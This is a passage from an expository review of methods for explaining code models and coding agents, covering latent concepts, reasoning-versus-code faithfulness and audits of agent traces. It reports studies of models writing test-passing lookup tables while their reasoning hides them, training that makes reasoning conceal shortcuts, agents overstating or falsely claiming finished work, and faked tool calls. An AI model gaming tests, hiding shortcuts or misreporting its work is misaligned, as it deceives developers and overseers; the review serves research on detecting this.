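*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues, 2025) searched CodeBERT, UniXcoder and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite for concepts in general. It grouped the activations of tokens from 30,000 pieces of code into 350 clusters per layer, so that tokens the model represents similarly are in the same cluster. One cluster contained `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `pow`.

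They first checked the clusters against the syntax of the code. In 328 of the 350 clusters in CodeBERT's last layer, at least 90 per cent of the tokens shared a syntactic label. They also edited the code without changing what it does and measured how much the clusters changed, as 1 minus the average Jaccard similarity. The average change was 0.288, and reordering statements changed the clusters most, by up to 0.47.

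The clusters can add detail to an attribution. If a method highlights `<` to explain why a model identified some code as PHP, the cluster may show whether the model represented the symbol as a comparison or as part of PHP's opening tag. Three researchers with programming experience judged such explanations. They thought the highlighted token alone explained the prediction in 24.3 per cent of cases, and that the cluster helped in a further 37 per cent where the token was not enough.

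The abstract describes this as a 37-point improvement in "human-centric explainability". The judges saw the model's prediction and a language model's account of how the cluster related to it, so the result measures only how convincing the explanations were, as in the CodeQ and FeatureSHAP surveys. Identifying a programming language is also very different from explaining a generated program. Sharma and colleagues did not alter the clusters, so there is no evidence that the model used them.

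### Who can use these signals

All these methods need access to a model's activations, and orthogonalization also needs its weights, so for now they are mainly useful to people who build or study models. A model builder could use a feature or cluster to form a hypothesis about a recurring failure, then test it by intervention or by changing the training data, with only a few experiments wasted if the hypothesis is wrong.

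Ranking is closer to being useful to developers. A tool could generate several programs and show the one with the highest correctness score, so the developer would not need to interpret anything. Ribeiro and Devanbu report that fitting a direction takes about four seconds and ranking about 0.4 seconds per task. But the ranking would first have to beat random choice consistently on a model's own programs, and running even a few tests might work better.

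A signal that points to particular lines would help a reviewer more. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) trains probes on the activations of each line to locate faults, much as Gros and Devanbu did. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) applies probes to agents, noting that earlier work covered only isolated snippets, single steps or an artificial language.

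## Checking whether a model's written reasoning matches its code

Finding signals inside a network requires access to its activations, but anyone can read the reasoning that many models write before their code. The model generates both the reasoning and the code one token at a time, and nothing guarantees that they agree, even though the reasoning looks like an explanation because it comes first and gives reasons for the program's design. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026), a study of code generation and bug fixing, therefore treats the reasoning as another model output.

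Suppose a model is asked to write a program that finds the largest even number in a list, and it first writes this plan: "Keep the even numbers, return None if there are none, and otherwise return the largest." A developer can compare the plan with the task to judge whether it is sound, then compare the code with the plan to judge whether the code carries it out. The code may, for example, crash on a list with no even numbers instead of returning None. Neither comparison shows whether the plan influenced the code, because the model might have written the same program without it. To test for that influence, the developer has to change the plan and have the model write the code again.

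The grading instructions in *ReCode* (2025) tell a language model to mark reasoning as sound only if the plan is right and the code follows it, and as flawed only if the plan is wrong and the code follows it. Solutions whose code departs from the plan get neither mark.

### Rating the quality of the reasoning

In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2025), 21 graduate students assessed the reasoning of six models on 100 Python tasks from BigCodeBench. The models included DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The students judged whether each step was essential and whether it followed from the earlier steps. They also listed each task's requirements, checked whether the reasoning addressed them, and noted any special cases it missed.

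The most common problem was incompleteness, which affected 44.5 per cent of the 600 pieces of reasoning, while contradictions were relatively rare. In 32.2 per cent, the reasoning left out special cases. For example, one plan for computing a correlation did not cover missing columns or non-numeric scores.

Agreement between raters was 0.93 for efficiency and logic and 0.86 for completeness, where 1 is perfect. These figures measure the reliability of scores averaged across three raters. For a single rater, such as a developer reading alone, the completeness figure would be about 0.68. The reported workload is inconsistent, because 21 people with ten tasks each would make 210 assessments, while three raters for each of 100 tasks would make 300.

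A reviewer can use ratings like these to decide which cases to test, but they are less useful for predicting whether the program works. The correlation between completeness and failure was only −0.22 on the 14 hard tasks and −0.10 on the others.

*Are They All Good?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,023 pairs of reasoning and code from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1. The tasks came from real software projects, and 813 of the programs failed their tests. Experienced developers and students looked for the causes of poor reasoning in the failed cases. They attributed 53.6 per cent of the problems to the request, for example because it did not say whether to sort in ascending or descending order. Someone improving a prompt could learn a lot from the reasoning, since it shows how the model filled such gaps.

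When the reasoning was correct, 18.5 per cent of the programs still contained errors, mainly because the code departed from the reasoning. Of the 210 programs that passed their tests, 25 (11.9 per cent) had an error in their reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models compensated for faulty steps with their general knowledge and their understanding of the context. If so, the code did not come from the written steps alone. The figures depend on the raters' judgement, and for failed programs the raters could see the error messages and a reference solution, which may have made them more likely to find fault with the reasoning.

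Raters in such studies compare a text with a task, so their ratings do not measure faithfulness. They would give a plan copied from a textbook the same marks whether or not it influenced the program. They would probably mark down an accurate account of a bad method, such as "return the answers that the tests expect". Xue and colleagues also asked every model to set out its reasoning in numbered steps, so the students rated reasoning that the models had organized for presentation. This was true even of DeepSeek-R1, which supplies its raw reasoning separately.

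One of the study's categories is a mismatch between claim and implementation, but the published example shows an unsound plan. The plan calls for vertical lines on a chart that needs horizontal ones. The program may have followed that plan exactly, in which case the code matches the written reasoning.

### Looking in the code for checks that the reasoning mentions

*Décalage* (Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues, 2026) compared the written reasoning of four open models, each with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, with the code they produced. The models worked from 166 sections of public requirements documents for systems such as a password manager and a web store. Each model planned the functions it needed and then wrote them in C++, giving three to six steps of reasoning before each function.

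Every section went through the process twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a security prompt. The ordinary prompt began "Write C++ code." The security prompt asked for secure and defensive code, with attention to input validation, memory safety and resource handling. The prompts were otherwise identical.

A program then counted the reasoning as mentioning a check if any step contained an expression such as "validate", "verify", "ensure", "check whether", "null" or "bounds". It counted the code as containing a check if it found a pattern such as a test for a null or empty value, a comparison of sizes, a statement that raises or catches an error, or a condition that makes the function return early. The comparison left out functions with empty bodies or only placeholder comments.

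| | Ordinary prompt | Security prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Functions whose reasoning mentioned a check | 966 | 1,372 |
| Share of these with a check in the code | 33.5% | 49.9% |
| Functions whose reasoning mentioned no check | 1,016 | 648 |
| Share of these with a check in the code | 12.9% | 16.7% |

The reasoning is informative, since a function was about three times as likely to contain a check when the reasoning mentioned one. Under the security prompt, the reasoning mentioned a check for about 86 per cent of the functions that contained one. But developers cannot treat a mention as proof, because under that prompt half of the functions whose reasoning mentioned a check did not contain one, and under the ordinary prompt two thirds did not.

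In one case, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B had to write a function that validates a website's HTML. Its reasoning described parsing the page, scanning it for harmful content and using particular libraries. But the function contained only comments and `return true`, so it would accept any page.

The security prompt changed the reasoning more clearly than the code. The share of reasoning steps about validation, memory and resources, threats or prevention rose from 7.1 to 18.1 per cent. The increase was no larger for security requirements, such as those about passwords, although the data could not rule out a moderate difference. The share of steps that referred to specific code fell from 46.5 to 38.2 per cent. The share of functions that were empty, trivial or placeholders stayed at about 28 per cent. Mahmud and colleagues think this pattern fits a model that adds cautious language whenever a prompt tells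 it to be careful.

### What word matching can miss

The comparison can produce both false matches and false mismatches. A function counts as a match if it contains any recognized check, even if the reasoning described a different one. For example, the program records agreement when the reasoning mentions scanning for harmful content but the code only tests for an empty string. It also counts calls to `find()` as checks, although they may be ordinary searches. It can miss a real check that uses an unusual pattern or sits in another function.

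Some steps counted as mentioning a check may not mention one either. The list for detecting these mentions includes "ensure", so a step such as "ensure that the total is printed" would count. The researchers removed generic words such as "ensure" from a separate measure of security content after two annotators, who labelled 150 reasoning steps to test that measure, rejected them. Some of the apparent mismatches may therefore be functions whose reasoning described no check.

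Nobody verified by hand whether the mentions and checks matched. The annotators also labelled 100 functions, but only for whether each was a stub and whether it carried out its purpose. If they read a sample of functions and marked whether each contained the check its reasoning described, their labels would show how far the 50 per cent figure is off.

The models were also very weak, with only 1 to 22 per cent of the assembled files compiling, depending on the model and prompt. Stronger models probably do more often write the checks they describe. But in a tentative test reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), even a leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, sometimes described its solutions with numbers that differed from those in its code.

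Even if a model's written reasoning matched its code perfectly, the reasoning might not have influenced the code. The requirement "reject invalid dates" could lead a model both to mention a check and to write one, without the mention having any effect. Mahmud and colleagues therefore claim only that the reasoning predicts the code too poorly to serve as evidence about it. They suggest showing developers the matching code next to each statement in the reasoning, or testing the statement automatically before accepting a function. Either would help a reviewer regardless of what caused a mismatch.

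### Testing whether the reasoning had an effect

Changing a model's reasoning directly tests whether it influences the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) did this with three open models, including DeepSeek-R1, on 50 questions that were not about code. It inserted a hint into the reasoning, let the model continue, and measured how often the answer still included its usual content. The inserted text affected the answers, but the models did not acknowledge it.

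Xue and colleagues asked models to solve coding tasks again with fewer reasoning steps. In one task, cutting the reasoning from seven steps to four removed the steps for reading and writing files, and the new program failed. This suggests that the missing steps mattered, but the changed request could also have caused the failure, and a second attempt with seven steps might have failed too.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set out more precisely what influence requires. Let P be the prompt, C the written reasoning and A the final answer, which here is the code. Faithful reasoning should have three properties:

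- sufficiency: H(A | C) is low
- completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0
- necessity: changing C changes A

H(A | C) is the entropy of the answer (the code) given the reasoning, so a low value means someone who read only the reasoning could predict the code. I(P; A | C) measures how much the prompt still helps to predict the code once the reasoning is known. If it helps a lot, the model may have used something from the prompt that it left out of the reasoning. Requiring the reasoning to be necessary for the code rules out reasoning that merely accompanies it.

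Changing the reasoning thousands of times during training would be too slow, so Jia and colleagues used gradients to estimate how strongly the answer depends on each token. If gₜ is the size of the gradient for token t, then:

dependence on the prompt = Σ gₜ over P / Σ gₜ over P, C and A

dependence on the reasoning = Σ gₜ over C / Σ gₜ over P, C and A

As with attribution, gradients describe only very small changes. The researchers tested the measures on science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. According to four judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4 per cent of cases and a distilled DeepSeek model in 54.3 per cent. The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. This agreement is weak evidence for the measures, because a random ranking of two models would be right half the time.

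### A lookup table behind ordinary debugging

Jia and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters to repair faulty programs. Each prompt contained a program and some tests, and the model received a reward if its repair passed those tests. A model can pass them without repairing anything by writing a lookup table that returns the expected answer for each test input but fails on any other input.

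In the published example, a program had to determine whether one pattern of symbols appears inside another. The prompt included eight tests and told the model not to use a lookup table. After ordinary training, the model wrote one anyway. In its reasoning, the model discussed empty lists and error handling, proposed a sensible search method, and never mentioned the test inputs. A developer who read this reasoning would expect a normal fix.

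During training, the 4-billion-parameter model learned to pass nearly all the visible tests, but its success rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32 per cent. Lookup tables became more common over the same period. After ordinary training, the model's written reasoning almost never revealed them.

The researchers tried four changes to the training, in which the model writes several solutions, each solution receives a reward, and an update adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. All four changes affected only the update.

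| Name | Change to the update | Lookup table appears in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | almost never |
| Gradient mask | the weights do not learn through direct connections from prompt to code | almost never |
| Update mask | the code cannot draw directly on the prompt | much more often |
| FACT | small disturbances make the prompt's internal representation less dependable | much more often |
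| CoT gradient | the weights learn directly only from the reasoning tokens | most consistently |

Some of these changes might work because a lookup table has to contain the test inputs, which are in the prompt. If the update does not let the code draw on the prompt, the model can learn to produce the table only by first copying the inputs into its reasoning. The gradient mask has a similar aim and improved disclosure in an arithmetic task but failed on code, so the results are hard to predict from the design.

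With CoT gradient training, the written reasoning disclosed the shortcut in nearly all solutions that used one, as judged by a language model. The 12-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. But models still learned to write lookup tables under all four changes, and their success on hidden tests stayed about the same. The added disclosure gives a reviewer, or a program that scans the reasoning, a better chance of noticing the shortcut.

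Disclosure also has a limited meaning here, because the main measure counted a lookup table as disclosed if the reasoning contained lookup code too. The reasoning could therefore be a draft of the program, without any statement that the program avoids the real problem. Such a draft scores very well on sufficiency because it almost completely determines the final code, but it gives no reason for using a lookup table. Drafts also score better on completeness, because a short, honest plan omits function names and other details that the code takes from the prompt.

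Jia and colleagues edited the model's reasoning only in arithmetic, not in the code experiment. They changed a hint in either the prompt or the reasoning and compared the effects. With ordinary training, the prompt increasingly mattered more than the reasoning, but with three of the four changes to training, the reasoning mattered at least about as much as the prompt. The equivalent test for code would be to delete the lookup table from the reasoning and see whether the model still writes one in its code.

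The effect may carry over to shortcuts that were absent in training. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on mathematics without hints and then given wrong ones. It followed them about as often after CoT gradient training as after ordinary training. But after CoT gradient training, the hint appeared in its reasoning in about 90 per cent of the cases where it followed the hint, while ordinary training made such mentions rarer.

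### Training reasoning to look good

Training can also make reasoning less informative. Google found this in a small run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's safety work on Gemini 4 Argon.

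As a rough calculation, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and its reasoning didn't mention 11 of them. If shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while those mentioned at all would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61 per cent drop would then mostly reflect less discussion of each shortcut. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen what looked like a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

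Google compared this with a similar run done after it had hidden the reasoning, presumably from the system that scored the model's work. In that run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions, though it rests on only two runs. According to *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, earlier studies have had mixed results on whether this kind of training makes reasoning less useful for monitoring.

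A measure of good reasoning can become less reliable for evaluation if developers also train on it. If they rewarded a model for reasoning that raters found complete, the model could learn to mention special cases that its code does not handle. The models in *Décalage* did something similar when prompted, without such training. *ReCode* proposes rewarding reasoning during training, which needs a safeguard against this. Requiring the code to carry out the plan would remove one way of earning the reward with words alone, but it would not reveal an influence that neither the reasoning nor the code shows.

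*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, argues that reasoning need not be faithful for most practical purposes, as long as people can use it to identify particular aspects of a model's behaviour. This is reasonable for a reviewer who only wants to catch lookup tables, but a developer who wants to know why the model chose a lookup table needs faithful reasoning. Even for the reviewer's purpose, evaluators have to keep measuring how many known shortcuts the reasoning reveals, using programs whose shortcuts they have identified from the code and hidden tests. They also have to keep the results out of the model's training reward.

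## Explaining what coding agents did and why they failed

A coding agent may read twenty files, edit three of them and run the tests several times before anyone looks at its work. The developer may then want to know how the agent arrived at its code, whether it did what it said it did in its closing message, and, if the run failed, where it went wrong.

The record of a run, often called a trace or trajectory, is a sequence of steps. At step t the model writes some reasoning rₜ and an action aₜ, such as a command to open a file. The software around the model carries out the action and returns a result oₜ. If x is the developer's request, the model chooses its next step on the basis of everything so far:

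hₜ = (x, r₁, a₁, o₁, …, rₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

By step 40, the request may be a tiny part of hₜ, so highlighting words in the request will explain little. But the record also contains evidence that a single completion lacks, such as the output of test commands. The model writes its own reasoning but does not normally write this output, so a developer can use the output to check some of the agent's statements.

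### What engineers make of an agent's reasoning messages

Many agents display their written reasoning as they work. Catalan and colleagues surveyed 36 people (26 from a large technology company and 10 students) about these messages, then held four 15-minute interviews. Each participant read one of 60 sample exchanges with Cline, an open-source coding agent. The exchanges came from Cline's planning mode, in which the agent reads code and proposes a plan but cannot change files.

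Participants valued the messages for transparency, trust, and the chance to scrutinize the output. The survey offered these as possible reasons for reading the messages, but participants wrote their complaints in their own words, so the complaints may be more informative. Many found the messages too long, and one wrote, "I get too lazy to read everything". Others complained of unfamiliar jargon or circular reasoning. Some felt the messages were detached from the conversation, as if the agent were talking to itself.

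Participants turned to the messages mainly when something had gone wrong. One experienced engineer said the messages made the tool worse to use when the output was correct, but became important when it contained errors. This habit saves time, but helps only with errors that somebody has already noticed. A developer has no reason to read the reasoning behind a lookup table that passes every visible test, like those in Jia and colleagues' experiment.

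Two participants suggested connecting the reasoning to the answer. Catalan and colleagues sketch a display in which selecting part of the reasoning highlights the code that resulted from it, and vice versa. The students in Kou and colleagues' study wanted a similar link between prompts and code. Such links would be claims about what influenced the code, so they would need the same tests of faithfulness as the reasoning.

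The study measured perceptions. No participant looked for a fault with and without the messages, and the researchers did not test whether the messages reflected what had produced the plan. Catalan and colleagues call the messages "indispensable", but the evidence shows only that people said they found them useful. They also expect the findings to apply when the agent is editing files. That is plausible, but the messages then compete for attention with edits, commands and test results.

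### Turning a failed run into an explanation

Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, tested whether an explanation of a failed run helps people more than the raw trace. The agent used GPT-4 to solve HumanEval problems under varying conditions, such as a limit of 1, 2, 5 or 10 attempts. It failed in 32 of 87 runs. A language model assigned each failure to a category, and the system then produced a diagram of the steps, a written account of the cause, and recommendations for preventing the failure.

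Ten software developers and ten people in non-technical jobs, such as product management and design, took part in the study. Each saw one failure as a raw trace, one with an explanation from a general language model of their choice, and one with the output of Joshi's system. They identified the cause and proposed a fix, which two experts rated.

| Measure | Raw trace | General model's explanation | Joshi's system |
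|---|---|---|---|
| Technical: minutes to understand | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Technical: root cause identified | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Technical: rating of fix, 1 to 5 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Non-technical: minutes to understand | 12.8 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Non-technical: root cause identified | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Non-technical: rating of fix, 1 to 5 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

Unlike most studies of explanations for code models, this one gave people a task and compared their performance with and without the explanation. The differences are large and all in the same direction. But the study had a single author, and each figure comes from ten people who saw one failure per condition. The failures differed in category and difficulty, and Joshi does not report rotating them among the conditions, so one condition may have had easier failures than another.

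The scoring is also unclear. Ten right-or-wrong answers can only give multiples of 10 per cent, so figures such as 42 and 89 per cent imply partial credit or several questions per failure. If the graders took the system's own categories as the correct answers, participants who had its report could have copied the cause from it. The experts also noted that the recommendations had directly improved participants' proposals, which counts as usefulness if the recommendations are right. The study did not measure whether the proposed fixes worked when applied.

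Joshi's classifier assigned 26 of the 32 failures to the right category, so about one report in five would be based on a wrong diagnosis. Technical participants rated their confidence at 6.1 out of 7 with the system and 3.2 with the raw trace. The next experiment should include some wrong diagnoses and measure how often people notice them.

The paper is also inconsistent about why the runs failed. Its table lists 18 failures from reaching the attempt limit, 9 from misunderstanding the problem, 2 from errors in logic, 2 from missing tests and 1 from poor planning. Yet the discussion attributes 43.8 per cent of failures to planning. That is 14 of 32, the share that did not involve the attempt limit, so Joshi may have counted all 14 as planning failures. The advice to improve planning through better prompts therefore has little support. Joshi also set the attempt limits, sometimes as low as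 one, so the most common cause of failure was partly a result of the experiment's design. Agents may fail for quite different reasons on large projects.

### Comparing an agent's report with its record

Joshi's system starts from runs known to have failed. More often, the agent reports success and the developer has to decide whether to believe it. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, treat such a report as a claim and look for proof in the record of the session. They analysed 45 sessions between one developer and GitHub Copilot's agent from April to October 2026. The sessions contained 893 episodes in which the agent edited code. An episode runs from one human message to the next.

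An episode counted as verified if the agent ran some check after its last edit, such as compiling the code, running it, running tests or opening the page in a browser. A rule-based program labelled 25.1 per cent of the episodes unverified. The first author then inspected 30 episodes with each label. Of those labelled unverified, 25 really were, and of those labelled verified, one was not. Correcting for these errors gives:

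0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 = 0.234

The agent ended about 23 per cent of code-editing episodes without a check (95 per cent confidence interval: 17 to 36 per cent). The first version of the rules gave a figure of 42 per cent because it missed many informal checks. Formal tests made up only 4.5 per cent of the checks, while running the changed program or script made up 40 per cent.

The agent also kept to-do lists. It marked 322 items complete after editing files for them, and 186 of these (57.8 per cent) had no check between the edit and the mark. This figure is not corrected for labelling errors, and it would include cases where the agent ticked off several items and then tested them together. Of 3,548 requested edits, 40 (1.1 per cent) failed or never finished, so a display that recorded requests rather than results would show changes that did not exist.

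In the prototype, "verified" means only that a check ran, so an episode with a failed test still counts as verified. The record would also miss any tests the developer ran outside the agent. An unverified episode is not necessarily a false report, because the code may work and the agent may not have claimed to test it. The rates come from one developer and one product, so they may not apply elsewhere.

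Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, measured how often agents' reports contain false or unsupported claims. They call a report unfaithful when the agent's record does not support it, which is different from faithfulness to the model's computation. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.2 per cent) of 435 reports from real sessions in public projects. They could not settle every claim, so the true share may be higher.

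To classify the errors, they examined 339 claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69 per cent overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had carried out every step it recorded, but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request that the user wanted updated had not changed.

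Another 12 per cent were faulty technical explanations, most of which gave causes that the evidence had not established. An agent investigating silent audio received an assessment that one component might not be getting any sound, but its final report stated as fact that the component carried no audio data. A developer who accepts the wrong cause will repair the wrong part. Such errors are probably more common than the sample suggests, since users are more likely to notice a page that still fails than an unsupported diagnosis.

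Yang and colleagues built a detector that used GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the record. It found 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found only 60 per cent. They used their own annotations as the correct answers, and they acknowledge that the detector may share some of their mistakes.

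Recent leading models overstate what they have done too. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on reviewing collections of files. The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 per cent of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5 per cent it did not mention the gap. The researchers made the tasks demanding because easier ones did not reliably produce the problem, so these rates are not typical of everyday work.

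Agents missed 58 per cent of the planted defects in runs where they falsely reported a complete review, compared with 32 per cent in runs where they opened every file. They missed even more, 77 per cent, in runs where they reported leaving some files unread, but their users at least knew that somebody still had to read those files.

Coding agents' admissions of incomplete work may be more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build and improve other agents, found nine final reports that the record contradicted, and in all nine the agent claimed to have finished. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 cases, the true error rate for admissions could still be above 10 per cent.

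These comparisons depend on an accurate record. Khan and Kumar K S store each event with a hash, a short code computed from the event and the previous hash. If someone changes an old event, the hashes no longer match, and their prototype detected a test alteration this way. But the hashes cannot reveal an entry that was false when the system stored it. According to Smyth and colleagues, the evaluation group METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from an incident in which agents hacked into Hugging Face's systems. The software that keeps the record should therefore run where the agent cannot access it.

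Complete records can expose secrets. Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of the 45 sessions. Their system avoids storing such secrets by discarding the text of messages, commands and files. The remaining record can show that a check followed an edit, but not what the check printed or what the agent wrote about it, so anyone investigating a failure would still need the original transcript.

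### Linking a line of code to the test that changed it

A reviewer may care more about one odd-looking line than about the whole run. *TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) records which test failure led to each change. A model writes a program and a set of tests. When a test fails, the model explains the cause and returns a revised program. The system compares the two versions and attaches the failed test, its output and the explanation to every piece of code that changed.

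Each piece of code in this history has a key, and the system sorts the pieces by key. A piece inserted between the keys 0 and 1 gets the key 0V, so the keys around it never change. Ordinary version control can show which revision last changed a line, but it does not normally connect the line to a failing test.

In one example, a program for Fibonacci numbers contains the line `if n < 0`. A reviewer would probably ask why the line is there. The code's history shows that a test required an error message for the input −1, and the reviewer can check this explanation by deleting the line and rerunning the test.

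The written explanations need more caution, because a record can link a change to a test and still give a wrong account of the fault. In an example about Roman numerals, the first program has no entry for 4, so it writes IIII instead of IV. The example plausibly traces a failed test to the missing entry. It then describes an error in the loop that supposedly breaks the conversion of 3999, but the loop shown already converts 3999 correctly, and the suggested correction would break it.

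A link to a test can also mislead. The repair may reformat a line unrelated to the failure, and the system will still link the failure to that line. A language model also writes the tests, and in several experiments the expected answer was wrong. If a line was changed to pass such a test, its history would correctly identify the test that prompted the change, but the change itself would be a mistake.

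Most of the code had no history of failure. In 30 small Python tasks, an average of 30 per cent of the pieces of code had a recorded failure when Grok-3-beta wrote the code and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the tests. When Gemini 2.0 Flash did both, the average was 20.7 per cent over 20 completed tasks. For the remaining code, the record shows only that the model wrote it at the start and never changed it. These figures are uncertain, because seven of the tasks that reportedly needed no repair have a failure recorded for a quarter of their code. Alssadi and colleagues did not test whether the histories help reviewers.

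### Looking for patterns across many runs

A global explanation of an agent has to draw on many runs. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) converted 2,500 runs of Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode into a common format with nine types of action, such as reading a file, searching or running a command. They then used fixed rules to flag patterns such as repeated searches for the same thing. In one task, two agents fixed the bug, but one took 10 steps and the other took 49, including several failed actions.

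The files an agent opened or edited did little to distinguish successful runs from failed ones. Which function it changed and how it finished the work were more informative. Repeated searching was the most stable sign of failure, but Shu and colleagues treat it mainly as an indicator of task difficulty. A difficult bug could cause both the searching and the failure, so stopping the searches might not help. They say their method does not identify the root cause of any single failure.

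Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, analysed about 154,000 runs by 38 models. They measured how far the code was from a known correct fix at each moment t:

D(t) = 1 − (parts of the fix already present / all parts of the fix)

Distance is measured to the closest known fix. An agent that has written three of a fix's four lines has a distance of 0.25. If it then deletes one of those lines, the distance rises to 0.5. Backtracking is the increase over the agent's lowest earlier distance, in this case 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the same share of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs, but Gemini's average backtracking peaked about three times as high.

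Backtracking is not always a fault. In one of Gemini's runs, undoing a change exposed a second bug, and the agent went on to solve the task. The measure also compares text, so a correct repair would appear far from a solution if it were written differently from all the known ones.

Gupta and colleagues also point out that a failure may begin outside the model. The editing tool may replace every occurrence of a function call when the model's plan was to replace only one, or the software may shorten a long output and cut out the test failure that the model needed as input. Records expose such cases very well, provided they contain both the requested action and its actual effect. An explanation based only on the model's reasoning would attribute the failure to the wrong part of the system.

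*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) reports a similar result from 143,209 runs, in which agents with nearly the same success rates worked in reproducibly different ways. For single failures, *CodeTracer* (2026) organizes the record into stages and tries to find the earliest stage critical to the failure. That could save a developer from reading hundreds of steps, but it doesn't explain why the model made the mistake.

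Language models can summarize these records, but they easily produce reasons that fit a known outcome. Li and Storhaug (2026), in *Reproducible, Explainable, and Effective Evaluations of Agentic AI for Software Engineering*, propose that researchers publish their agents' records or summaries of them. As a demonstration, they had a model compare three agents on ten runs in which each agent decided whether a code change fixed a known security vulnerability. The model's explanation was that the Llama-based agent did better than the Qwen-based one because it followed verification steps more strictly.

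Qwen had failed in all ten selected runs, so it could not have come out ahead. The instructions also told the summarizing model whether each agent had succeeded and asked it to summarize why, which invites plausible explanations that may be wrong. Li and Storhaug acknowledge the risk of bias and suggest cross-checking with several models. Hiding the outcomes and choosing runs without regard to who failed would help more.

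### Why a log does not show the reason for a choice

Suppose an agent opens a file of tests and then writes a lookup table of the expected answers. The log shows that the answers were available to the model before it wrote the table, but does not prove that seeing them led to the table, because the model might have written one from the examples in the request alone. Even if the log also contains the model's sentence "I will handle the cases directly", that sentence may not give the real reason.

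A log can still rule out some explanations. If no earlier step put a settings file's contents into the model's context, the agent cannot have based a decision on reading that file. The decision may have relied on a guess or on a public version of the file in the training data, but a report that the agent "checked the settings" is false.

Finding the reason requires changing something and running the agent again. A researcher can restore the project and the record to the moment before the choice, change one item, such as the expected answers, and let the model continue. Each version needs many runs, since the agent may act differently each time. The effect of the item on action a is:

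effect = p(a | hₜ) − p(a | hₜ with the item changed)

If the agent writes a lookup table in 18 of 20 continuations with the test file and in 2 of 20 without it, the file almost certainly affects whether the agent writes one. This is the perturbation test for prompts applied to a run, and it has the same weaknesses. The changed record may look unnatural, for instance if a later message refers to the removed file, and another file may contain the same answers.

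To find which step caused the failure, a researcher can also keep the record unchanged up to a suspected step, replace the agent's action there with another, and see whether the run then succeeds. This can show that editing the wrong function made the run fail, but not why the model picked that function.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the agent do what it reported? | The recorded actions and their results |
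| Does the finished code pass a check? | The result of a check run after the last edit, on the right version |
| Which step caused the failure? | Repeated runs with a different action at that step |
| Why did the model choose that step? | Repeated runs with part of its input changed, or experiments inside the network |

A reviewer deciding whether to merge a change often needs only the recorded actions and a relevant check that passed. Repeated runs are easier to justify for someone who has to change how the agent behaves.
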